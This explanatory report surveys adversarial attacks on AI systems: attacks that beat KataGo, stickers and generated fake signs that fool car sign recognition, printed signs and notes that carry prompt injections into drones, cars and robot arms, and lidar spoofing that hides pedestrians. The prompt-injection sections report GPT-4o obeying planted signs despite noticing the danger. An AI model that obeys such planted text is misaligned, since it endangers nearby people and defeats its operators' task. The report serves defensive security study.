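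For the first defence, the developers started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from hand-built positions containing rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from recapturing. They also found new versions of the ring. The developers added examples of both to training in February 2024, but another attacker beat the version released that May with a larger, longer ring.

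The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against each attacker it had trained against, but it did much worse against the attacker from the last round, which it had not met in training. They also trained a separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions. Training it took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, and it still found its own ring-based attack.

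For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. The new program therefore used a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. It also lost to a ring, although the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

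The table gives the attackers' success rates against each whole program, including its search. The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 version | New kind of attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
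| Hand-built positions, December 2023 version | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

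The attacker's success depends heavily on the search budget. It beats the nine-round program 81% of the time at 512 visits, but much less often at 4,096. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make attacks impractical to find. But 512 visits is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play, and each defence failed against at least one attacker even at 65,536 visits.

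In these cases, training fixed the examples it contained but generalised poorly to similar ones. A person would see a ring around a small group and a ring around a large one as the same problem, but they were apparently different enough to the network that learning to handle one did little to help it with the other. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore strange positions. They did not test that explanation directly.

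### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved the networks but has not settled whether they can resist a determined attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues presented a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring and let the original cyclic attacker play them out. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network judged rings better, but the attacker had not practised against either network. The vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but 78% to the adapted attacker at a much larger budget.

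KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The earlier experiments give little reason to assume that these improvements in ordinary play carry over to play against a trained attacker.

Two events in the summer of 2026 show how different the two kinds of play can be. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), he won the second game by simplifying the opening and protecting that lead, which is a normal way to use a handicap.

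A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported the remark, which is an expert's opinion and not a test of any particular program. It is consistent with the results of Pelrine, who could give an earlier KataGo nine stones and still win with the trick, while the best player in the world needed two stones from the program to win a match by good play.

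### Average and worst-case performance

Let w(σ) be the probability that KataGo beats an opponent σ, and let P(σ) be the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Its average performance is

Σ P(σ) · w(σ)

and its worst-case performance is

min_σ w(σ)

KataGo's average win rate depends on which opponents it happens to face, but its worst-case win rate does not. Suppose that one opponent in 10,000 uses the cyclic attack and wins 97.3% of the time, and that KataGo beats everyone else. The attack then lowers KataGo's average win rate by about 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in a table of results. But despite years of training that made its average superhuman, KataGo's worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%, and a better attacker could lower it further.

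Language models show a related but milder gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so the problem was inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

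Some of that drop is expected even if errors are independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already failed, so the 85.8% does not describe easy questions in general. Nobody searched for the variant most likely to defeat a particular model, the way Wang and colleagues searched for ways to beat KataGo. The exam therefore measures something between average and worst-case performance. This is still closer to what a safety engineer needs than a single-try score, because a component that reads the same kind of scene thousands of times a day has to be right every time.

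### Whether Go is a fair test

Few machines face an opponent like KataGo's, who chooses half of the moves, wants the program to lose and can practise on a copy without limit. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did, so the failure must have been very rare against ordinary players. An engineer who had estimated the failure rate from those games would have been roughly right until people learned the trick. The rate could then have risen without any change to the program, because its opponents had changed.

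Go is otherwise an easy setting for building a reliable program. The rules never change, the program receives the exact state of the whole board, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Tseng and colleagues chose the game partly for these reasons. A car's camera receives far more varied inputs, so the failure of three defences in Go is a bad sign for defences in cars.

The comparison with Go is closest where someone would gain from a failure and can practise causing it. An attacker can buy a car, study its perception system and try out many tricks before using one in traffic. Determined opponents of a military system may find it harder to obtain a copy, but they could practise on a similar system, as people did when they carried the cyclic attack from one Go program to another. Before such a system goes into service, its developers need to pay people to attack it.

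Unlike a Go program, a hospital's X-ray model has no opponent, because patients have no reason to deceive it. The crews of two aircraft on converging courses also both want to avoid a collision. In these settings, how often a component fails under real conditions matters more than whether an extremely contrived input can make it fail, since such an input may never occur. Rare inputs still occur by chance when a component is used often enough. A failure that affects one encounter in a million would happen about once a week in a fleet with a million encounters a week.

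## Road signs altered to fool cars and robots

An attacker can try to fool a car's camera without touching the car, by putting a sticker on a road sign, which anyone can reach. But the attacker has less control than in the experiments on stored photographs, because tiny, exact changes to pixel values rarely survive printing, camera movement or changes in light.

### Stickers that fooled academic networks

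Researchers got around this problem by allowing the change to be visible. They confined it to a sticker or poster, made it as bold as necessary, and searched for patterns that worked on average across many distances, viewing angles and lighting conditions. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a stop sign could make a neural network misread the sign or fail to detect it. The work led to headlines about stickers confusing self-driving cars, although the researchers had tested neural networks, not cars.

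Most later attacks are either hiding attacks, which make a network miss a real sign, or appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that does not exist. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, looked for hiding attacks that had worked on printed signs and had also transferred, meaning that a pattern computed for one network fooled others. They found three, by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). The original papers reported transfer success rates averaging 51.6%.

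That component-level figure describes how often a network missed the sign in individual camera frames. Nearly all the networks were academic. Only Jia and colleagues had tried their hiding attack on a production car, and they did not name the car's model.

### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Wang and colleagues (not the group that attacked KataGo) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, and agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which. Car 1 could recognise only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and Car 2 both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers computed each of the three attacks for two publicly available networks. This made 30 combinations of function, attack and network, and they tested each combination in three drives.

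None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. On academic networks, two of the attacks did about as well as the originals and the third did better, so errors in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the attacks' failures on the cars.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at the 5 mph speed limit there. An attack counted as a success if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it (before passing a stop sign, or while passing a speed limit sign). This criterion measures the whole sign-recognition system as the driver experiences it, but not whether the car would brake.

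All the cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run. The table compares the attacks' transfer rates with their results on the cars.

| Hiding attack | Success on other networks, as first reported (component) | Success on production cars (whole sign-recognition system) |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 3 of 30 runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 3 of 30 runs |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 30 runs |
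| All three | 51.6% | 6 of 90 runs (6.67%) |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked on all three runs, and both were attacks on Car 2's stop-sign function. The same car read altered speed-limit signs correctly.

An engineer could not have predicted this pattern from the published rates. The attack that had worked best on academic networks was the only one that never worked on a car. The least successful attack on those networks hid a stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs when the researchers computed it for one of the two public networks, but in none when they used the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms, or may be using an older network design, but they could not inspect the system to check.

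Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers explain that three runs of every sign already took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed in the time needed for 30. The overall result is much firmer, because about 46 of the 90 runs should have succeeded if the average success rate of 51.6% had applied to production cars, and only six did.

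Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the figure includes all sales of five brands, among them one brand they did not test and many models they never drove.

### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone, which they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present until they had passed its location, however long that took. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually keeps an object for three seconds at most.

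The design makes sense on the road, because a truck may block the view of a stop sign just before the car reaches it. It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach to a sign into m moments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If a hiding attack succeeds at moment i with probability hᵢ, and the moments are independent, the chance that it hides the sign from the whole system is

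h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An appearing attack that succeeds at moment i with probability aᵢ needs only one success, so its chance is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ)

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of 20 moments has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of hiding the sign throughout. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of faking a sign at least once, even though the hiding attack looks nine times better when judged on the component alone. When both attacks have the same success rate at every moment, the appearing attack always does at least as well on the whole system, because succeeding every time is one way to succeed at least once. With a 50% success rate at each of five moments, the chances are 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for faking one.

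These results depend heavily on speed. A car that can read a sign from 45 metres away and needs one second to store it would have about 20 chances to do so at 5 mph, the speed used on the parking roof, and about three at 30 mph. With three chances, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 73% of the time and the appearing attack 27%. The rooftop test may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. A car that can store a sign in much less than a second would have more chances at any speed.

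The result also depends on the assumption that the moments are independent. An attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next, because the light and the angle have hardly changed. If each attack succeeded or failed at all 20 moments together, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, the same as their component-level rates. Real approaches to a sign probably fall between this case and full independence.

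Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to frame-by-frame measurements of printed stop signs, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph and an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Eykholt's attack succeeded 56.8% of the time against the component but an estimated 6.6% of the time against the whole system. It hid the sign in practically every frame from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car would still have detected it. The rate dropped from 47.5% to 5.2% for Jia's attack and from 87.1% to 45.1% for Zhao's. An appearing attack by Zhao's group, by contrast, reached 87.6%.

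Memory cannot fully explain why the production cars resisted the attacks. Every attack on Car 1 failed even though that car did not remember signs, and the only car fooled was Car 2, which remembered stop signs. The researchers describe memory as one possible major factor, and the differences between academic and commercial networks probably matter too.

### Fake signs on production cars

The arithmetic suggests production cars should be more vulnerable to fake signs, and a later test supports this. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but networks detect as signs. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each set-up, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of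 runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist.

Only 21% of the 121 people surveyed thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Ma and colleagues traced the difference to the features that people and networks use. When they generated stop signs without the lettering, 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but the network detected one in 82% of the pictures. The network's rate fell further, to 62%, when they removed the usual shape, and to 69% when they removed the usual colour.

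The production cars only displayed the false signs, so the test does not show that they would have braked. Ma and colleagues connected sign recognition to a self-driving system in a simulator, and the simulated car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for three older kinds of fake sign, which the network detected only at short range. A single detection can therefore make the car stop only if it comes early enough for the car to react. On a motorway, a sudden stop for a fake sign could cause a rear-end collision.

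A manufacturer could limit the damage without improving the network. A map would show that a motorway has no 5 km/h limit, and a simple rule could reject a reading so far from the previous one. Wang and colleagues identified 13 brands that offer sign recognition and, in the brands' public material, found no evidence that 12 of them combine the camera with another source. Such checks would help less with a fake stop sign at a junction where a real one would be plausible.

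### Machines that read instructions

A conventional sign recogniser matches images against a fixed list of signs, so if somebody holds up a sheet of paper with a sentence on it, the recogniser ignores it. Engineers are now experimenting with vision-language models to plan the actions of cars, drones and robots. These models take pictures and a written request and reply in words.

Such models are attractive because they have learned from vast collections of pictures and text, so they may cope with scenes missing from the machine's own training data. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out that autonomous vehicles have struggled with road workers who direct traffic using signs and gestures. A model that understands written language could follow such directions, but it could also follow a sign held up by someone with no right to direct traffic.

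This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and it began with chatbots. The prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. A chatbot receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a document can pass for an instruction. When the model's input comes from a camera, text on a sign or any other object in view can do the same.

Simple labels can mislead models that match pictures with text. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that CLIP would classify an object as whatever was handwritten on a label attached to it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a later benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

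Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, distinguish these prompt injections from stickers on stop signs. A sticker corrupts perception, so the network fails to detect what is there. In a prompt injection, the model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as instructions, so training it to see more accurately does not help.

### Signs that hijack a robot's decisions

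Burbano and colleagues tested prompt injection on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one empty and one crowded. In the second, a car had to decide what to do in traffic, for example while pedestrians were crossing in front of it. The third task was to find a particular police car from the air. The attacker put a sign on the crowded roof in the first task, in the street in the second, and on an ordinary car in the third.

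Plain signs did not always change the driving model's decision. When the researchers showed it two simple signs with instructions to go ahead, its decision was still to stop for the pedestrians. They then changed only the colours of one sign, and the decision changed to proceed. For the main experiments, they used a program to search for the most effective wording and colours.

The headline success rates were 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing. The detailed results give 92.0% to 92.5% for tracking. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, a summary from UC Santa Cruz, where most of the team works, gives 68.1% for landing. The drone pictures came from simulators, and the driving pictures were photographs of real streets.

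The researchers also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic car in a university corridor. Another robot blocked the way, so the safe command was to stop. The next table shows how often two models chose the attacker's option. The results for the first three tasks come from pictures that the search program had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
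|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The claim of at least 87% on a real vehicle therefore holds for OpenAI's GPT-4o but not for InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. InternVL also made many of the same choices with no sign in view, and in the driving task the sign raised the rate of those choices by only 18 percentage points.

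These are component-level rates, including those for the robotic car. The researchers photographed the scene with the car's camera under different conditions and scored the model's commands. Their best system-level evidence comes from a flight simulator in which the drone acted on the model's answers. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it flew to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when there was one, even though its height, angle and lighting kept changing.

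GPT-4o's written explanations show that it had noticed the danger. In one case, it described the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then told the car to move forward because the sign suggested this was safe. The model would have passed a test that checked only whether it noticed obstacles.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand a sign that the model follows. The wording generally mattered more than the appearance, but both had an effect. On the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the program also chose the colours. UC Santa Cruz reports that the team does not fully know why appearance matters so much. Until somebody finds out, developers can't assume that a model that ignores one version of a sign will ignore another.

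### Later attacks with less knowledge

Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the same model and knew its general instructions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who could not interact with the deployed machine and did not know what its user had asked it to do. In simulations with ten models, attacks using printed text still succeeded between 70% and 98% of the time on tasks that included planning and navigation. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the success rate was above 80% under changes in distance, lighting and motion blur.

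Patterns without readable text can also fool vision-language models, but the evidence is mixed on how easily. When Burbano and colleagues tried one on the landing task with a different model, it worked 10% of the time, at a size that covered most of the roof. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, had more success with patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Across three driving models, a pattern computed for one kept 73% to 91% of its effect on another. The transferred patterns influenced the models in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the frames in which the decision mattered, so discarding brief errors would not have removed their effect.

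Attackers may not need a search program either. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary printed notes placed on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The researchers wrote 20 notes, photographed the table from above and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. The notes had the intended effect in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting in the same place never caused an error of this kind.

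Notes that only labelled a basket never fooled the robot, but notes worded as if they had the authority of an operator, a system or a safety rule did so between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the robot's task was phrased. Giving the robot an explicit sorting rule made it easier to fool, apparently because a note could then change that rule.

Samarakoon and colleagues also read the models' explanations and separated two reasons for the differences between models. In almost every successful attack, the explanation mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly

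P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or 27%, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207, or 5%. Gemini mentioned the notes most often, in 52.1% of trials, but obeyed 56.4% of those it mentioned. Newer models that read small or distant text more reliably will raise the first factor, so they will be safer only if the second falls enough to more than offset that rise.

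### Defences and their cost

The same study tested three defences. One added an instruction to ignore any text in the scene. Another asked the model to check its plan against the original task in a separate step. The last used text-recognition software to find all the writing in the picture and cover it before the model saw it. These are the component-level attack success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
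|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack and did not hurt the fruit-sorting task, because it requires no reading. But a robot that fetches medicine has to read the label, and a car has to read "road closed". *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes the dilemma: a machine that ignores all text in view misses genuine safety warnings, while one that accepts all text can be manipulated.

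Authentication, such as a code proving who put up a sign, would help in a warehouse where the owner controls every sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that it would not work on public streets or in disaster zones, where a machine may have to take directions from strangers. They think the machine should instead check whether an instruction suits its situation and mission. Liu and colleagues want to limit which behaviors text in the scene can change. Under such limits, a sign could make a car slow down or choose another route but could never cancel the rule against driving at pedestrians. An engineer could enforce that rule outside the model, as long as a separate sensor detects the pedestrians.

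The low numbers in the table also come from notes that nobody had adapted to the defences. In Go, attackers that had been adapted to the defences defeated them. Samarakoon and colleagues leave testing adapted notes to future work.

### Comparing cars on sale with research prototypes

The attack success rate was 6.67% against production cars and 81.8% against a driving model. The experiments differ in too many ways to conclude from these rates that adding a language model makes a car 12 times easier to fool.

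Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from commercial products that recognise a few types of sign and, in three of the four cars, remember them. Burbano and colleagues added signs to scenes in front of research software that accepts any sentence. The type of attack may account for much of the gap, because adding something false also worked better on production cars, where the fake signs made by Ma and colleagues succeeded in 97% of runs.

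The attackers also differed in how much they knew about the target model. Wang and colleagues had to compute their patterns on public networks and hope that they transferred to cars whose software they had never seen. Burbano and colleagues could try signs on the target model and keep those that worked. A manufacturer that uses a widely available model gives attackers the same opportunity. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that attackers can succeed even without testing signs on the target model, because many models respond to written language in similar ways.

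The results were also measured differently. Wang and colleagues counted one result for a production car's whole approach to the sign, while each picture counted separately for the driving model. How the model's answers to single pictures affect a car's behavior depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a car receives a command from the model at five successive moments and commits to braking at the first "stop". If the answers are independent, a sign that produces "proceed" on 87.8% of single pictures would get the car to drive past only 52% of the time. If the car instead commits to the first "proceed", the same sign would almost always succeed.

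## Lasers that erase obstacles from a lidar's view

When a camera photographs an altered road sign, the picture is accurate but the network misreads it. Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, and an attacker can corrupt its distance measurements before any network processes them. This is spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or component false signals that it registers as real.

### How lidar finds an obstacle

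A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. The distance to the surface that reflected the pulse is

d = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between the pulse and its echo. Dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. The echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions and usually completes 10 to 20 scans a second. Each echo becomes a point in space, and the points from one scan form a point cloud.

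A learned detector turns the point cloud into a list of objects. PointPillars, a widely used design, divides the ground into small squares and condenses the points above each square into a short list of numbers. This produces a grid that a neural network can process much like an image. The network outputs boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

An ordinary lidar cannot directly tell its own light from other light. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) notes that any light arriving while the receiver is open can pass for an echo. The electronics then pick out a peak in the received signal. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026), during an attack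 this peak is generally one of the attacker's pulses, because those pulses are stronger than the real reflection.

### Phantom and missing obstacles

An attacker can use false light to make a car's lidar detect a phantom obstacle or miss a real one. A phantom can make the car brake hard in moving traffic and be hit from behind. If the lidar misses a real obstacle, the car can drive into a person or another vehicle.

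Like a fake road sign, a phantom object may need to appear only briefly, while a pedestrian has to stay hidden until it is too late to stop. With lidar, however, creating a phantom is harder than hiding an object, because the attacker has to match the timing of the sensor's scan to give the phantom a chosen shape. An attacker can hide an object by flooding the receiver with pulses, which scatters the measured points at random and destroys the object's shape.

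*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* covers nine lidars, including both older and newer models. Takami Sato, one of the researchers, said in an article by Brian Bell of UC Irvine that phantoms with a chosen pattern work "only on first-generation LiDAR systems". Erasing objects from view also worked on newer models, and the team hid five real cars.

### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

Early demonstrations took place at close range. Jonathan Petit said he could "spoof thousands of objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lasers pose risk to self-driving cars, researcher finds* (2015). A team that included University of Florida researchers later created a blind spot large enough to hide a moving pedestrian, in work for the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium. But in the earlier physical tests listed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato,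 Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), no target approached at more than 5 km/h, and no attack reached beyond 15 metres.

Sato and colleagues set up their equipment beside a rented private road. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the equipment and 2 metres outside the lane. A licensed driver drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards the pedestrian four times at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The equipment aimed at the moving sensor from up to 110 metres away. A learned detector processed the scans but did not control the car.

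The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, with the attack at 60 km/h and without any attack. These component-level rates are for the sensor and detector together.

| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar, attack | First lidar, no attack | Lidar with fingerprinting, attack | Lidar with fingerprinting, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
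| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

The main result, at least 96% success down to 20 metres, comes from the first lidar. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, plus another 8 metres if it takes half a second to react. It would therefore probably hit a pedestrian standing in its lane if it first detected them at 20 metres.

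The 96% rate applies to individual measurements, not to the whole approach. At 60 km/h, a car travels from 30 to 20 metres away in 0.6 seconds, enough time for six scans at ten per second. If errors were independent, the detector would have a 22% chance (1 − 0.96⁶) of finding the pedestrian at least once, though one late detection might not be enough to stop the car.

The second lidar used pulse fingerprinting to recognise its own light, so Sato and colleagues designed a new attack to get around this. The attack hid the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, its reported success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. The 50% figure is therefore not evidence that the attack had any effect at that distance.

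In separate low-speed tests, Sato and colleagues attacked a whole system, a vehicle controlled by the open-source self-driving program Autoware. The vehicle approached an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, the researchers projected a phantom wall in front of the vehicle as it travelled at 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack lasted.

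No single test combined high speed with automated driving. The researchers also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. Autoware is research software, and they did not test a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own defences. Before publishing the study, they informed companies that use lidar in automated vehicles.

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) consider it difficult to create phantoms within 5 metres of a modern lidar. A more distant phantom could still cause hard braking if the car's software predicted that it would move into the car's path.

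The known lidar spoofing attacks are research demonstrations, and no malicious case on a public road appears to have been publicly documented. The lack of documented cases is only weakly reassuring, because the light is invisible and an investigator would probably need the sensor's data to recognise an attack. Sato and colleagues describe their equipment as expensive but see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads.

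### Why a perfect detector can still fail

A better network could in principle read an altered stop sign correctly, but lidar spoofing can succeed even if the network has no fault. Let g(s) be the measurement that an undisturbed sensor makes of a scene s, and let f be a perfect detector, so that

f(g(s)) = the objects in s

for every scene. Suppose an attacker replaces g(s) with g(s′), where s′ is the same street without the pedestrian. The detector then correctly lists the objects in s′, which is the wrong answer for the real street. Better training cannot solve this, because a detector that receives only the measurement has no way to distinguish the two scenes.

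Flooding is less convincing because it leaves a patch of scattered points unlike any real street. A separate check could often recognise the attack, but recovering what was there is much harder. Yoshida and colleagues applied two standard noise filters to flooded point clouds, and neither could restore any object.

The Autoware crash also shows that the problem is not limited to machine learning. The vehicle's detector was a conventional program that grouped neighbouring points by a fixed rule, and it failed because most of the points on the mock car were missing.

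### How current detectors cope

Attacks often leave some real points behind, and some detectors use them better than others. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) compared nine detectors on recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset that they had altered in software. In some tests, they deleted points from a slice of the lidar's view around a real vehicle, at rates taken from Sato and colleagues' measurements. In others, they inserted phantom vehicles.

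The table gives component-level attack success rates for four of the detectors. The ordinary score is a standard measure of detection accuracy, where higher is better.

| Detector | Ordinary score | Removal, 20° slice (all points) | Removal, 60° slice (90% of points) | Phantom, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 100% | 77% | 32% |
| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 68.6 | 100% | 68% | 37% |
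| MSF, 8 scans | 74.4 | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 scans | 74.9 | 99% | 50% | 50% |

When only a tenth of the points remained, PTT still detected the vehicle half the time. But across the nine detectors, those most resistant to removal attacks also tended to detect the most phantom objects. An engineer who chose a detector by its ordinary score would therefore gain protection against one attack but lose some against the other.

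The researchers trace the weakness to a common training method. To give a detector more examples, developers copy vehicles from one scan and paste them into others, sometimes in places where a real lidar could not have detected them. A phantom is also a pasted vehicle, so a well-trained detector may have learned to accept it. To test this, they added a memory of earlier measurements to one detector. Its ordinary score and its resistance to removal improved, but it accepted more phantoms in five of six settings. This result fits the explanation, but training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles would test it more directly.

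Combining several scans gave limited protection because the detectors depended mostly on the latest one. In a test with a 40° slice, a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans missed the hidden vehicle about 47% of the time when only the latest scan had been altered.

The removal rates include only scans in which the simulated attack fired, so they overstate how often a vehicle would stay hidden during a whole approach.

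### Defences inside the sensor

Manufacturers introduced randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another. Randomised timing varies the moment of each pulse, which makes it hard for an attacker to place false points in a chosen shape. It does not stop flooding, and weak randomisation still lets some false points through. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), existing attacks can succeed more than 35% of the time on industry-grade detectors.

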